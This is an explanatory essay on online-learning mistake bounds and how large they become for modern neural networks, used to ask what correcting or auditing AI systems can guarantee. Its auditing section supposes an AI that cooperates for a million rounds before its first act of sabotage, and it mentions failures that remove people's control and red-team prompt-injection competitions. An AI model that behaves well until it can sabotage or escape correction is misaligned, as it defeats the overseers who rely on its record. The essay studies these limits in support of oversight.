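# Logarithmic mistake bounds at the scale of modern neural networks

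## What does a logarithmic mistake bound say?

Online learning is a branch of machine learning theory that studies learners that are corrected as they predict, with no separate training period. A standard measure of their performance is the mistake bound, a cap on the number of wrong predictions a learner can make over any sequence of inputs, however long. If a learner starts with a finite list of possible rules, one of them correct, and predicts by majority vote, the cap is the base-2 logarithm of the length of the list. This is the number of times the list can be halved before one rule remains, and it grows slowly. The learner can make at most 20 mistakes with a list of about a million rules (2^20), and at most 30 with a list of about a billion (2^30).

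The result is relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. If repeatedly correcting an AI system resembles this kind of learning, the system can make only a finite and apparently small number of mistakes. But a modern neural network can compute so many different functions that even the logarithm of their number may be in the billions or trillions. Whether a bound that large is useful depends on what it guarantees and what it assumes.

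### The protocol

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, describes learning as a series of trials. In each trial, the learner receives an input, predicts the answer (yes or no, in the simplest case), and then finds out whether it was right. In an example from Dekel and White's (2012) lecture notes, *Introduction and Mistake Bound Analysis*, the learner reads the temperature and humidity every day, predicts whether it will snow, and then sees whether it did.

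In the online protocol, an adversary who knows exactly how the learner works may choose all the inputs and their order. Much of learning theory instead assumes that inputs are random draws from a fixed distribution, so that past inputs resemble future ones.

Some restriction on the adversary is still necessary. Without one, as Sutherland and Hu (2025) point out in their lecture notes, *Online Learning*, the adversary could declare the opposite of every prediction to be correct, so every prediction would be wrong. The usual restriction uses a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate functions that each give an answer for every possible input. The target is the function that gives the correct answer on every input, and realizability is the assumption that the target is in H. The halving bound depends entirely on this assumption, which Dekel and White call strong, and unrealistic in practice,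 because a perfect classifier does not always exist.

The adversary does not have to choose a target in advance. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, notes that the adversary only needs some function in the class to agree with all the answers so far at every point in the sequence. The functions that agree make up the version space, which starts as the whole of H, can only shrink, and always contains the target.

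### One hypothesis at a time, or a majority vote

The obvious strategy is to pick any hypothesis in the version space, follow its predictions until an answer refutes it, and then switch to another. Each mistake removes at least the hypothesis the learner was following. The target is never removed, so the learner makes at most |H| − 1 mistakes, where |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class.

Some classes reach that cap. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) uses the singletons, functions that are true at exactly one point. (In that paper, the learner submits a whole function and receives a counterexample, an input on which the function is wrong, but the argument carries over.) Consider the 16 singletons on 16 points. The learner guesses that the function is true at point 1, and the adversary presents point 1 and answers "no". The learner then guesses point 2, and the adversary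 presents point 2. After 15 such mistakes, one singleton remains. If the points are binary strings of length 20, the same strategy forces 1,048,575 mistakes.

The halving algorithm polls the whole version space instead. It works out what every surviving hypothesis would answer on the current input and predicts the majority answer, breaking ties either way. If the prediction is wrong, everything that voted with the majority is wrong too, and the learner strikes out at least half of the version space in one go. After M mistakes at most |H| / 2^M hypotheses remain. The target is always among them, so at least one remains:

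1 ≤ |H| / 2^M, and therefore M ≤ log2 |H|.

That is the whole proof. It makes no reference to what the functions compute or how the inputs arise.

Suppose H contains all 16 ways of answering yes or no on four inputs, A, B, C and D. On A the vote is tied at 8 to 8, so whichever answer the learner predicts, the adversary can declare it wrong and leave 8 hypotheses. Mistakes on B, C and D reduce these to 4, 2 and then 1. The learner has now made four mistakes and can't make a fifth, because the only hypothesis left is the target. Even splits are the adversary's best case. If the vote on the first input in another class of 16 were 11 to 5, a wrong majority prediction would leave 5 hypotheses, which allow at most two more mistakes, or three in all.

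Littlestone observes that the theorem also holds for a learner that updates only after a mistake. This makes the model a better fit for systems whose users give feedback only on bad output.

He also points out that the bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them, because the adversary controls the order of the inputs. With the 16 hypotheses above, the adversary can present A a million times before it ever presents B. This weakness matters a good deal for safety because, within this model, a long record without mistakes is no evidence that the learner has used up its mistakes.

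The protocol also does not allow for people who change their own input in response to the current rule, as a loan applicant might rearrange their finances to meet a published criterion. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) covers such cases. In one of its examples, the same person, who should get a "yes", appears in every round. Each hypothesis accepts exactly one position, and no two accept the same one. If any one hypothesis were the rule, the person would move to the position it accepts and rightly get a "yes". But a majority vote rejects every position, so the person has no reason to move and wrongly gets a "no". The learner cannot eliminate any hypothesis, because each would have classified this person correctly on its own, so it makes the same mistake for ever. The halving proof does not apply here because it needs every hypothesis to face the same input as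 the learner.

### More than two possible answers

AI systems usually choose among more than two answers. Halving still works, provided that the learner is told the correct one. The learner predicts the answer that the most hypotheses support, even if they are not a majority. Suppose w hypotheses support this answer and c support the correct one. If the prediction is wrong, these are two separate groups and c is no larger than w, so c is at most half of the version space. Only those c hypotheses survive. For example, if 16 hypotheses split 6, 5, 3 and 2 over four answers, the learner predicts the answer with 6 supporters, and at most 5 hypotheses survive a mistake. The same inequality holds if the hypotheses have unequal weights and the learner adds up their weights instead of counting them.

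The learner may make many more mistakes if it is told only that its answer was wrong. In the example, it can rule out the 6 but not the 3 or the 2, so 10 hypotheses remain. With k possible answers, the winning answer may have as little as 1/k of the vote, and repeating the halving argument with that share gives a bound of about k times the natural logarithm of |H|. For 2^20 hypotheses and 1,000 possible answers, the bound is nearly 13,900 mistakes, compared with 20 when the learner is given the correct answer each time. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) remarks that users typically flag a model's response as wrong without supplying a better one.

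### The Littlestone dimension

For some classes log2 |H| is a loose bound, and the standard example is the class of singletons. While more than two singletons survive, the majority answer at every point is "no", because only one singleton is "yes" there. The learner can therefore go wrong only at the target's own point, and that mistake identifies the target. Once two remain, any mistake leaves only the target. So on 16 singletons halving makes at most one mistake, while the logarithmic bound is four and the learner that follows one hypothesis at a time can make fifteen.

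The Littlestone dimension of a class is the smallest mistake bound that any deterministic learner can guarantee for it. Its formal definition uses mistake trees, which one can think of as plans for the adversary. A mistake tree of depth d has d levels of nodes, and each node holds an input and has two branches, one for each answer. The tree works if, for every route from top to bottom, some hypothesis in H gives the answers along that route. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that works, or infinity if there is no deepest one.

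An adversary with a working tree of depth d presents the top input, waits for the learner's prediction, declares it wrong and moves down the branch for the other answer. It can do this d times, and some hypothesis will fit all the answers it has given, as the rules require. No learner can therefore guarantee fewer than d mistakes.

Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm has a mistake bound of exactly d. It works like halving but compares the two camps in the version space by their Littlestone dimension and predicts with the larger. Suppose the version space has dimension d and the prediction is wrong, but the surviving camp still has dimension d. Then the other camp also has dimension d, and joining a working tree of depth d from each camp under the current input would give a working tree of depth d + 1, which contradicts the version space having dimension d. So every mistake lowers the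 dimension by at least one. Halving, which compares the camps by the number of functions in each, can be slightly worse. Littlestone gives a class of nine functions on which halving can make three mistakes and the optimal algorithm at most two.

A tree of depth d has 2^d routes, and each route needs a different hypothesis, so the Littlestone dimension of a finite class never exceeds log2 |H|. It can be far smaller. The class of singletons, in which each hypothesis labels exactly one point "yes", has dimension 1 however many points there are. A tree for this class can have one level, but a second level would need two different hypotheses below the "yes" branch, and only one singleton labels any given point "yes". Gourdeau gives the example of singletons on the real line. That class is infinite, so log2 |H| is infinite too, but a learner that predicts "no" until its first correction makes one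 mistake.

Other infinite classes have no finite bound. Sutherland and Hu consider thresholds between 0 and 1, functions that output "yes" from some cut-off upwards and "no" below it. The adversary can forever present the midpoint of the interval in which the cut-off may still lie and contradict the learner's answer. Littlestone shows that a class of only 2^n thresholds has dimension n, the full logarithm. How loose the logarithm is depends on how the functions in a class overlap, not on how many there are.

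The result for singletons also depends on letting the learner use functions outside the class, which real systems may not be able to do. A learner that predicts "no" everywhere is using such a function, since it is not a singleton. Braverman and colleagues argue that updates to a deployed model usually change parameters within a fixed architecture, so the corrected model is still in the class. If the learner must always propose a member of the class, a worst-case adversary can force n − 1 wrong proposals on n singletons, even though the Littlestone dimension is 1.

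They recover a good bound by weakening the adversary. It must pick counterexamples in a way that treats the proposal and the target interchangeably, such as choosing at random among the points where the two disagree. A wrong singleton disagrees with the target at only two points, its own and the target's, so a random counterexample reveals the target half the time. They prove that for every finite class, the expected number of proposals then grows in proportion to the Littlestone dimension d, provided the learner hears the correct answers and knows how the adversary picks counterexamples. If the learner hears only that its answer is wrong, and there are k possible answers, the number grows at most in proportion to d × k × log k, and some classes need that many. *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (2013) gives a similar upper bound for the ordinary online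 protocol, 4k × log k times the dimension.

### Where the bound came from

The argument is older than its current terminology. Littlestone and Angluin, both writing in the 1988 volume of *Machine Learning*, trace it to Barzdiņš and Freivald (1972), *On the prediction of general recursive functions*, which studied how to predict a function's next value from the earlier ones. Podnieks (1977), *Computational complexity of prediction strategies*, reports their result that for any numbered list of functions there is a strategy that predicts the n-th function with at most log2 n errors. Podnieks also proved that the computing time such strategies need for the m-th prediction can be doubly exponential in m. Podnieks (1981), *Прогнозирование следующего значения функции* (on predicting the next value of a function), in Russian, describes the vote itself for functions whose values may be any natural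 number. It also shows that a strategy can keep the average number of errors over all n functions in a finite list to at most half of log2 n, and that for some lists no deterministic strategy does noticeably better.

Angluin framed the vote as a way to learn from counterexamples to a complete proposal. Littlestone showed that a learner with a mistake bound of M can be turned into one that needs at most M + 1 proposals in Angluin's setting. He added mistake trees and the optimal algorithm.

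### Two uses in alignment

The theorem does not depend on who the learner is. In alignment, the learner could be the AI system, which people correct, or an auditor trying to find out what goals the system has.

| | Correcting the system | Auditing the system |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | the AI system | the auditor |
| Hypotheses | behaviours the system could have | goals the system could have |
| Target | the intended behaviour | the system's actual goal |
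| Prediction | what the system does with an input | what the auditor expects the system to do |
| Mistake | the system acts wrongly and someone corrects it | the system does something the auditor did not expect |
| Realizability | the system is able to compute the intended behaviour | the actual goal is on the auditor's list |

Braverman and colleagues supply a formal model of correction, with language models and recommendation systems in mind. A company deploys such a system, revises it when users report failures, and deploys it again. Each mistake is a failure in front of a real user, so bounds of 20 and 20 billion differ greatly in practice, although both are finite. The halving bound describes what an ideal learner could achieve with the same class of functions as a trained network. It does not guarantee anything about the network, which does not predict by taking a vote over a version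 space.

An auditor, by contrast, could actually run the majority vote if the list of candidate goals were short and each goal were precise enough to predict what the system would do in a given situation. With 1,000 candidates and the true goal among them, majority voting limits the auditor to 9 wrong forecasts. A wrong forecast in a test environment may do very little harm, while one that people rely on after deployment could do a great deal, but each counts as one mistake in the bound. If two remaining goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the auditor has tried, both stay in the version space, and the auditor may not yet have made the mistake that would tell them apart.

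The auditor has some control over the length of the list. But when the learner is the network, its architecture fixes the class, and log2 |H| may be in the billions or more for current models.

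## How large is the bound for a modern network, and what would be small enough?

What a neural network does with an input depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so there are only finitely many possible settings. One parameter of b bits can take at most 2^b values, and N such parameters can take at most 2^b multiplied by itself N times, which is 2^(bN). Each setting computes one function. The hypothesis class therefore has at most 2^(bN) members, and the halving bound becomes

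M ≤ log2 |H| ≤ log2 2^(bN) = bN.

The bound is at most the number of bits needed to store the network. A toy network with three parameters of two bits each has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 settings, and a majority vote over them makes at most 6 mistakes.

Taking the logarithm reduces a list of a million rules to a bound of 20 mistakes. But the number of possible settings of a network grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so its logarithm still grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Doubling the number of parameters squares the number of settings and doubles the bound.

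### From billions to trillions

For a network with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the bound is 7 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.12 × 10^11, or 112 billion mistakes. The number of possible parameter settings has about 34 billion digits.

Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for a larger network, Mistral Large 4, which gives a bound of about 1.7 × 10^13 mistakes at 16 bits per parameter. The model is a mixture of experts, so each piece of text passes through only some of the parameters, in this case 52 billion. The formula still uses all 1.05 trillion because a hypothesis has to give an answer for every input, and different inputs use different parameters, so any of them can affect which function the network computes.

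Storing the parameters less precisely reduces the bound in proportion. At 4 bits each, it is 4.2 × 10^12. A file of S bits can have at most 2^S different contents, so the size of a real file gives a check on this figure. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts the 4-bit version of the model at about 610 gigabytes, or 4.9 × 10^12 bits. The excess is probably due to parts of the network that the file stores more precisely. Lautier also mentions a version compressed to 233 gigabytes, for which the bound is still 1.9 × 10^12, and notes that there is no public measurement of what the compression loses. That loss matters for the theorem too, because a coarser format gives a smaller class, which is less likely to contain the target.

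All these figures are upper limits, partly because many settings compute the same function.

### When is a bound vacuous?

A bound is vacuous if it is true but too large to rule out anything of practical concern. Whether a large bound is vacuous depends on what you compare it with.

A learner that makes T predictions can't make more than T mistakes, so a bound of M mistakes adds nothing until T is larger than M. After that, it limits the average error rate to M / T. To guarantee an average error rate of at most 1% from a bound of 1.68 × 10^13, the learner would need to make 1.68 × 10^15 predictions.

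In practice, the bound for an AI system can be compared with the number of corrections developers can supply, the number of interactions the system has after deployment, and the number of serious failures people would tolerate.

### Corrections from developers

Developers often collect corrections as preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same request and a label for the better one. They train a reward model on the pairs, then use it to score responses when training a chat model. Preference pairs fit the online protocol well because the reward model predicts which response is better and the label gives the right answer.

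Many of these datasets contain tens of thousands of pairs. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses 60,000, 12,000 of them with human critiques, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses 82,000. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs, to their knowledge the largest curated collection at the time, and trained on 26 million of them. Only about a million pairs came from the stage that involved people, and language models supplied many of the labels in that stage.

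The bound for Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits is about 650,000 times the 26 million labels. The largest reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on these pairs are much smaller, at 8 billion parameters, but their bound at 16 bits is still 1.28 × 10^11, nearly 5,000 times the number of labels. A 16-bit network would need fewer than about 1.6 million parameters for its bound to fall below 26 million. These comparisons understate the gap, because they count every label as the correction of a mistake, while a model gets many pairs right before it sees the label.

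This doesn't mean that the reward models learned badly. Liu and colleagues report that one of their 8-billion-parameter models outperformed all existing open reward models on seven benchmarks. The bound describes the worst case over every possible sequence of inputs, and a learner may do far better on the inputs it receives. But the theorem doesn't explain such performance, and it doesn't guarantee it on inputs unlike those in the benchmarks.

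Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system fail, are closer to the adversary of the online protocol. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, which led to more than 62,000 policy violations by 22 models. In a later competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) recorded 8,648 successful attacks by 464 participants. At the first competition's rate of one violation in 29 attempts, finding 1.68 × 10^13 violations would take nearly 500 trillion attempts. Even the 62,000 figure overstates the number of mistakes as the theorem counts them. If a model stays the same during a competition, participants can exploit one flaw many times, whereas a learner that updated after each failure would not repeat the same mistake on the same input.

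Hiring more people would not supply enough corrections. Someone who wrote one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would produce 120,000 annually. At that pace, 1.68 × 10^13 corrections would take 140 million person-years, and those for the network with 7 billion parameters would take more than 900,000 person-years.

### Interactions after deployment

Users vastly outnumber developers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's Adam Fry said in November that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that a system with an audience of this size received one correction a week from every user, and that each correction dealt with a new mistake. A network the size of Mistral Large 4 would then reach its bound after

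1.68 × 10^13 / 1.2 × 10^9 = 14,000 weeks,

or about 270 years. At 4 bits per parameter it would take 3,500 weeks, or 67 years. The network with 7 billion parameters would get there in 93 weeks, less than two years.

In principle, the largest audiences could supply enough corrections to reach the bound for the smaller network. But each correction follows a failure in front of a user, and the guarantee would allow the system to fail every user every week for 93 weeks. The scenario also assumes that users supply correct answers and never contradict one another. A single false correction can eliminate the target from the version space, after which the halving proof no longer applies.

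### What counts as a round

The bound is no longer vacuous if each token (a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes) counts as a round. OpenAI reported more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its APIs, the interfaces that connect other companies' software to its models, when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users. At that rate, the number of rounds would pass the bound of 1.68 × 10^13 mistakes in under a day. Over a year, the bound would limit the error rate to about one token in 470.

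A round in the theorem could be one token, one complete answer, or a whole task such as writing and testing a program. The number of rounds changes with this choice, but the bound does not, because each setting of the parameters determines what the network does in a round of any size, provided that it picks its tokens without randomness. The table divides the same traffic into rounds of these three sizes, using illustrative lengths for the answer and the task.

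| One round is | Rounds per minute | Time to reach 1.68 × 10^13 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| a token | 15 billion | 19 hours |
| an answer of 500 tokens | 30 million | 13 months |
| a task of a million tokens | 15,000 | 2,100 years |

Counting by tokens makes the bound look best, but it is also the hardest count to justify. Halving needs the correct answer after each mistake, and nobody tells a deployed system what each of its tokens should have been. In pre-training, when a language model learns to continue existing text, the text supplies each next token, but realizability fails. The same opening words continue differently in different documents, so no function from the preceding text to a single next token is always right.

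People usually judge whole answers or tasks, which often have no single correct response for them to supply. If they say only that the result is wrong, the bound again grows by a factor of roughly the number of possible answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible answers of 500 tokens, and multiplying the bound by a number near that size makes it useless. So the bound looks tighter for the unit on which feedback is unavailable or inconsistent than for the answers and tasks that people assess.

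When mistakes are counted in small units such as tokens, the count may also be a poor measure of harm. One wrong token may replace a word with a synonym or drop the "not" from a medical instruction. An answer with 40 wrong tokens may contain only one error that a reader would care about.

### A clean record

Because the adversary controls the order of the inputs, a system with a long clean record may still have all its mistakes ahead of it. Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, gives an example in which each hypothesis predicts ones up to some point and zeros afterwards. Suppose there are five such hypotheses, which switch to zero after 10 rounds, a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion, and the third is the target. A majority vote correctly predicts "one" for the first million rounds, discarding the first two hypotheses when they switch too early. In round 1,000,001 the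 target predicts "zero", but the other two remaining hypotheses still predict "one", so the learner makes its first and only mistake. If the learner is an auditor, a one might stand for cooperation and a zero for sabotage, and the auditor would have a perfect record until it missed the first act of sabotage.

A learner that kept the whole version space, the list of surviving hypotheses, could calculate the maximum number of mistakes it had left, which is log2 of the number of hypotheses on the list. Nobody can keep that list for a class of up to 2^(1.68 × 10^13) settings. Hutter also considers a predictor that combines all computable hypotheses, and observes that in general one can't determine when its errors will occur.

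In practice, people treat a clean record as evidence of a low error rate, and they are right to if the inputs are independent random draws from a fixed distribution and the system does not change. A million rounds without an error then support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3 in a million. At 1.2 billion interactions a week, that still allows up to about 3,600 errors a week. This conclusion relies on random sampling, not on the mistake bound, and it no longer holds if the inputs change or if someone chooses them to cause a failure.

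### How many serious failures are tolerable?

A typing slip and a disaster each count as one mistake toward the bound. If no single mistake can cost more than c, the total cost is at most c × log2 |H|, and the theorem gives no tighter limit. For example, a system that makes twenty mistakes satisfies a bound of 20 whether each one costs a cent or a billion dollars, so the total could be 20 cents or 20 billion dollars.

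In the theorem, an adversary picks the inputs and could pick only those on which a mistake is serious, so every mistake could be serious. Any smaller share would have to come from knowledge about the system and its use. If the share were one in a billion, a total of 1.68 × 10^13 mistakes would include about 16,800 serious ones. Leaving the harmless inputs out of the count does not lower the bound, because the network still has the same number of parameters and bN is unchanged.

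To guarantee at most 10 mistakes by counting alone, the class must have fewer than 2,048 functions. Even a single 16-bit parameter can take 65,536 values, which gives a bound of 16 mistakes.

Some failures cannot be tolerated even once. The theorem assumes that another round follows every mistake, but a mistake that disables the people who supply the corrections, or removes their control over the system, ends the learning process on which the bound depends.

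A bound of zero requires a class with only one function. If two functions differ on an input, an adversary can use that input to force a mistake from any algorithm that has to act on its own prediction and can't ask for the answer first.

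## How many different functions can a network compute?

The bound of bN mistakes comes from counting all 2^(bN) parameter settings. Many settings compute the same function, so counting different functions instead gives a smaller bound. This bound is the network's capacity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of different functions its architecture can compute.

Duplicate settings, which compute the same function, have to be extremely common to lower the bound much. If each function has F settings, the bound falls by only log2 F. For a 16-bit network with 7 billion parameters, a billion settings per function would lower the bound by about 30, from 112 billion. Halving the bound would require an average of 2^(56 billion) settings per function.

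### Settings that compute the same function

A simple neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results and a constant (its bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the total. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and the layers between the input and the output are its hidden layers.

The order of the neurons in a hidden layer doesn't affect the function the network computes. If two neurons swap places and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. A layer of U neurons has U! possible orders, where U! is U × (U − 1) × … × 1.

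Rescaling can also leave the function unchanged. ReLU, a common activation function, passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels this out. If a neuron is dead, so that it outputs zero for every input, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the function.

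Szymanski, McCane and Albert (2018), in *The effect of the choice of neural network depth and breadth*, counted functions after allowing for reordering. If each of W weights can take V values and hidden layer l has U_l neurons, the number of functions is at most of the order of

V^W / (U_1! × U_2! × … ),

with one factorial for each hidden layer. "Of the order of" matters for small networks. One of their examples has one input, one output and four hidden neurons with three parameters each. With two values per parameter it has 2^12 = 4,096 settings, and dividing by 4! = 24 gives about 171. The actual count after reordering is 330, because a setting in which some neurons have identical weights has fewer than 24 distinct orders. With three values per parameter such coincidences are rarer, and the two figures are closer, at about 22,100 and 27,405.

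Reordering accounts for only some of the duplicates. When Szymanski and colleagues ran the 4,096 settings on 1,001 inputs between −1 and 1, they found only 41 different functions with ReLU and 125 with the smoother sigmoid activation. The exponent therefore falls from 12 bits to 5.4 with ReLU and 7.0 with sigmoid.

The saving from reordering is large because each neuron in this network has only three parameters. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, reordering removes log2(4,096!), or about 43,000 bits. But if the previous layer also has 4,096 neurons, the 4,096 × 4,096 weights between them take up 2.7 × 10^8 bits at 16 bits each. The saving is then only 0.016%, because reordering saves at most 12 bits per neuron, while each neuron's incoming weights take up 65,536 bits.

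Rescaling saves at most 16 bits per neuron, because the new value of any one nonzero incoming weight determines the scaling factor, and a 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 values. Together, reordering and rescaling remove about 0.04% of the bits in the matrix.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a larger symmetry in their attention layers, which move information between positions in a text. In the basic design, each head in the layer uses two of its matrices only through their product. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the matching inverse therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. If the two matrices have 4,096 × 128 weights each, the invertible matrix has 128 × 128 entries, and the saving is at most 1.6%. It is probably much smaller in practice, since rounded weights rarely give exactly the same product.

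Dead neurons let many weights change at once without changing the function, but only in the settings that have them. Even if all but one in a billion settings had dead neurons, leaving those settings out would lower the exponent by only 30.

### Counting functions directly

Counting the functions themselves is more reliable than listing symmetries, because the list may be incomplete. Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The Capacity of Feedforward Neural Networks*, count them for networks of threshold neurons, which output 1 if their total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and the weights can have unlimited precision.

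A single neuron with n inputs has 2^n possible input strings, which form the corners of an n-dimensional cube. The neuron divides them with a flat boundary, outputting 1 on one side and 0 on the other. For n of at least 4, a flat boundary can divide S points in at most S^n ways. With S = 2^n, this gives at most 2^(n²) functions, so the capacity of a neuron with n weights is at most n² bits, or n bits per weight.

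Neurons in later layers receive fewer distinct inputs if an earlier layer is narrow. A layer of 10 threshold neurons can produce at most 2^10 patterns, and no later layer can increase that number. Adding up the limits for all neurons gives an upper bound for layers of sizes n_1 to n_L, where n_1 is the size of the input:

capacity ≤ the sum, for k from 1 to L − 1, of min(n_1, …, n_k) × n_k × n_(k+1).

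The upper bound holds if every layer except the output has at least four neurons. Baldi and Vershynin also prove that the capacity is at least a constant fraction of the same sum, but they do not give the constant's value. This lower bound also requires n_j to be larger than 18 × log2(L × n_k) for every pair of layers j and k with j before k, which stops layers from growing too quickly.

Take a network with layers of 100, 100 and 1. The sum is

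100 × 100 × 100 + 100 × 100 × 1 = 1,010,000 bits.

The network has 100 × 100 + 100 = 10,100 weights, so the upper bound is 100 bits per weight. The lower bound does not apply, because 18 × log2(300) is about 148 and the layers have only 100 neurons. For much wider networks with one hidden layer, Baldi and Vershynin show that the capacity approaches the upper bound.

Even with unlimited precision, this network can compute only finitely many functions, because beyond some point finer weights no longer change any answer. But the result doesn't improve on bN at ordinary precision. With its 101 biases, the network has 10,201 parameters, which take up 163,216 bits at 16 bits each, far less than the formula's 1.01 million. The formula gives less than 16 bits per weight only where the input or an earlier layer is narrower than 16. Language models aren't threshold networks, and even if the formula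 carried over to them, it would not lower their bounds, because they are much wider than that.

### Why depth can reduce the count

Replacing the hidden layer of 100 neurons with three hidden layers of 50 keeps the parameter count at exactly 10,201 but lowers the upper bound at unlimited precision to 752,500 bits. The first hidden layer can output at most 2^50 patterns, so each later neuron receives at most 2^50 different inputs, compared with 2^100 in the original network.

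Depth has a stronger effect if the number of neurons stays the same. N neurons in L equal layers have a capacity of the order of N³ / L², partly because neurons spread over more layers have fewer connections. Baldi and Vershynin suggest this drop in capacity helps explain why deep networks often avoid overfitting (fitting chance patterns in the training data).

Szymanski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that deeper networks with the same number of parameters compute more functions. With two values per parameter, their example with two hidden layers of two neurons has 1,128 functions, compared with 330 for a single layer of four, when networks that differ only in the order of their neurons are counted once. The two results assume different precision. When each weight has only a few possible values, the main limit is V^W, and the deeper network has fewer duplicates because its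 neurons can be ordered in only 2! × 2! = 4 ways, compared with 4! = 24 for the single layer. At unlimited precision, the main limit is the number of patterns that reach each neuron.

At 16 bits per parameter, storage limits each of the two networks with 10,201 parameters to 163,216 bits. Accounting for reordering lowers that limit by about 525 bits for the shallow network and 643 for the deep one. The deeper network has more duplicates in this case, contrary to the general conclusion of Szymanski and colleagues, but the difference is less than 0.1% of the total.

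### How many bits can training store?

The calculations so far give upper limits on the number of functions, while memorization experiments give an approximate lower limit. Suppose a network can learn any of 2^K different sets of random answers. Each set requires a different function, so the architecture must be able to compute at least 2^K functions, and its capacity is at least K. Experimenters can only try a few random datasets of each size, so they have to assume that the model would learn the others equally well.

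Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on sequences of 64 random tokens. They drew each token from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random tokens have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored information about them. The researchers measured how many bits the model's predictions saved when used to compress the sequences. As they added sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters.

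Training in 32-bit rather than 16-bit precision doubled the storage but raised the average measured capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues note that these are lower bounds on what the models could hold, because training may not find the best parameter values.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested memorization of facts instead of random tokens. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each one attributes such as a birth date, university and employer, and wrote these facts out in varied sentences. Each person's attributes, excluding the name, contained about 47.6 bits of information. Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits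 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

They also tested mixtures of experts, the design that Mistral Large 4 uses. Models with 32 experts used just 8.8% of their parameters on each input, yet ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much information per parameter. This supports counting all of a model's parameters in the bound.

The number of bits stored per parameter varies with the task and the training. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter when small transformers learned random labels. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, obtained 3.95 bits when they trained all the parameters of a small model on random tokens. They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed, and found 2.0 to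 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Measurements taken early in training were 14 to 34% lower than the final ones, so some of the variation between experiments may come from stopping training too soon.

Researchers disagree about whether storage grows in proportion to size. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes the growth as linear, at a few bits per parameter. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that poor tuning and short training have hidden much faster growth. They searched for the narrowest transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. Across sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the width needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

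That result leaves out the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each item in the vocabulary. In the largest test, the rest of the network had 4,617 parameters, while the facts carried about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, those parameters could hold fewer than 148,000 bits, so most of the information must have been in the table, which contained 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest sets, and the figure shows signs of levelling off. This agrees well with Allen-Zhu and Li.

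Theory allows more facts per parameter, but only with higher precision. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) that the number of parameters needed to memorize a set of facts is about the square root of the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors. A million yes-or-no facts would take on the order of 1,000 parameters. Storing a million random answers takes a million bits, so each parameter would need about 1,000 bits of precision. With 16 bits per parameter, the network can still store at most bN bits.

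### Effective parameters near a trained solution

A particular trained network may need far fewer parameters than it has, even if its architecture can compute a vast number of functions. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameter settings can compute the same function, measures this with the local learning coefficient.

The starting point is a trained solution at which the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is lower than or equal to that of every nearby setting. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains, one then takes all the nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of this minimum, and measures their volume. As ε approaches zero, the volume shrinks roughly as

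V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (−log ε)^(m − 1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, while c and m are constants that matter less. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the parameters can change more without affecting the loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + y². The settings with a loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If y has no effect and the loss is x², those settings form a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is 1/2. In an ordinary model where all d parameters matter independently, λ is d/2, so one can read 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

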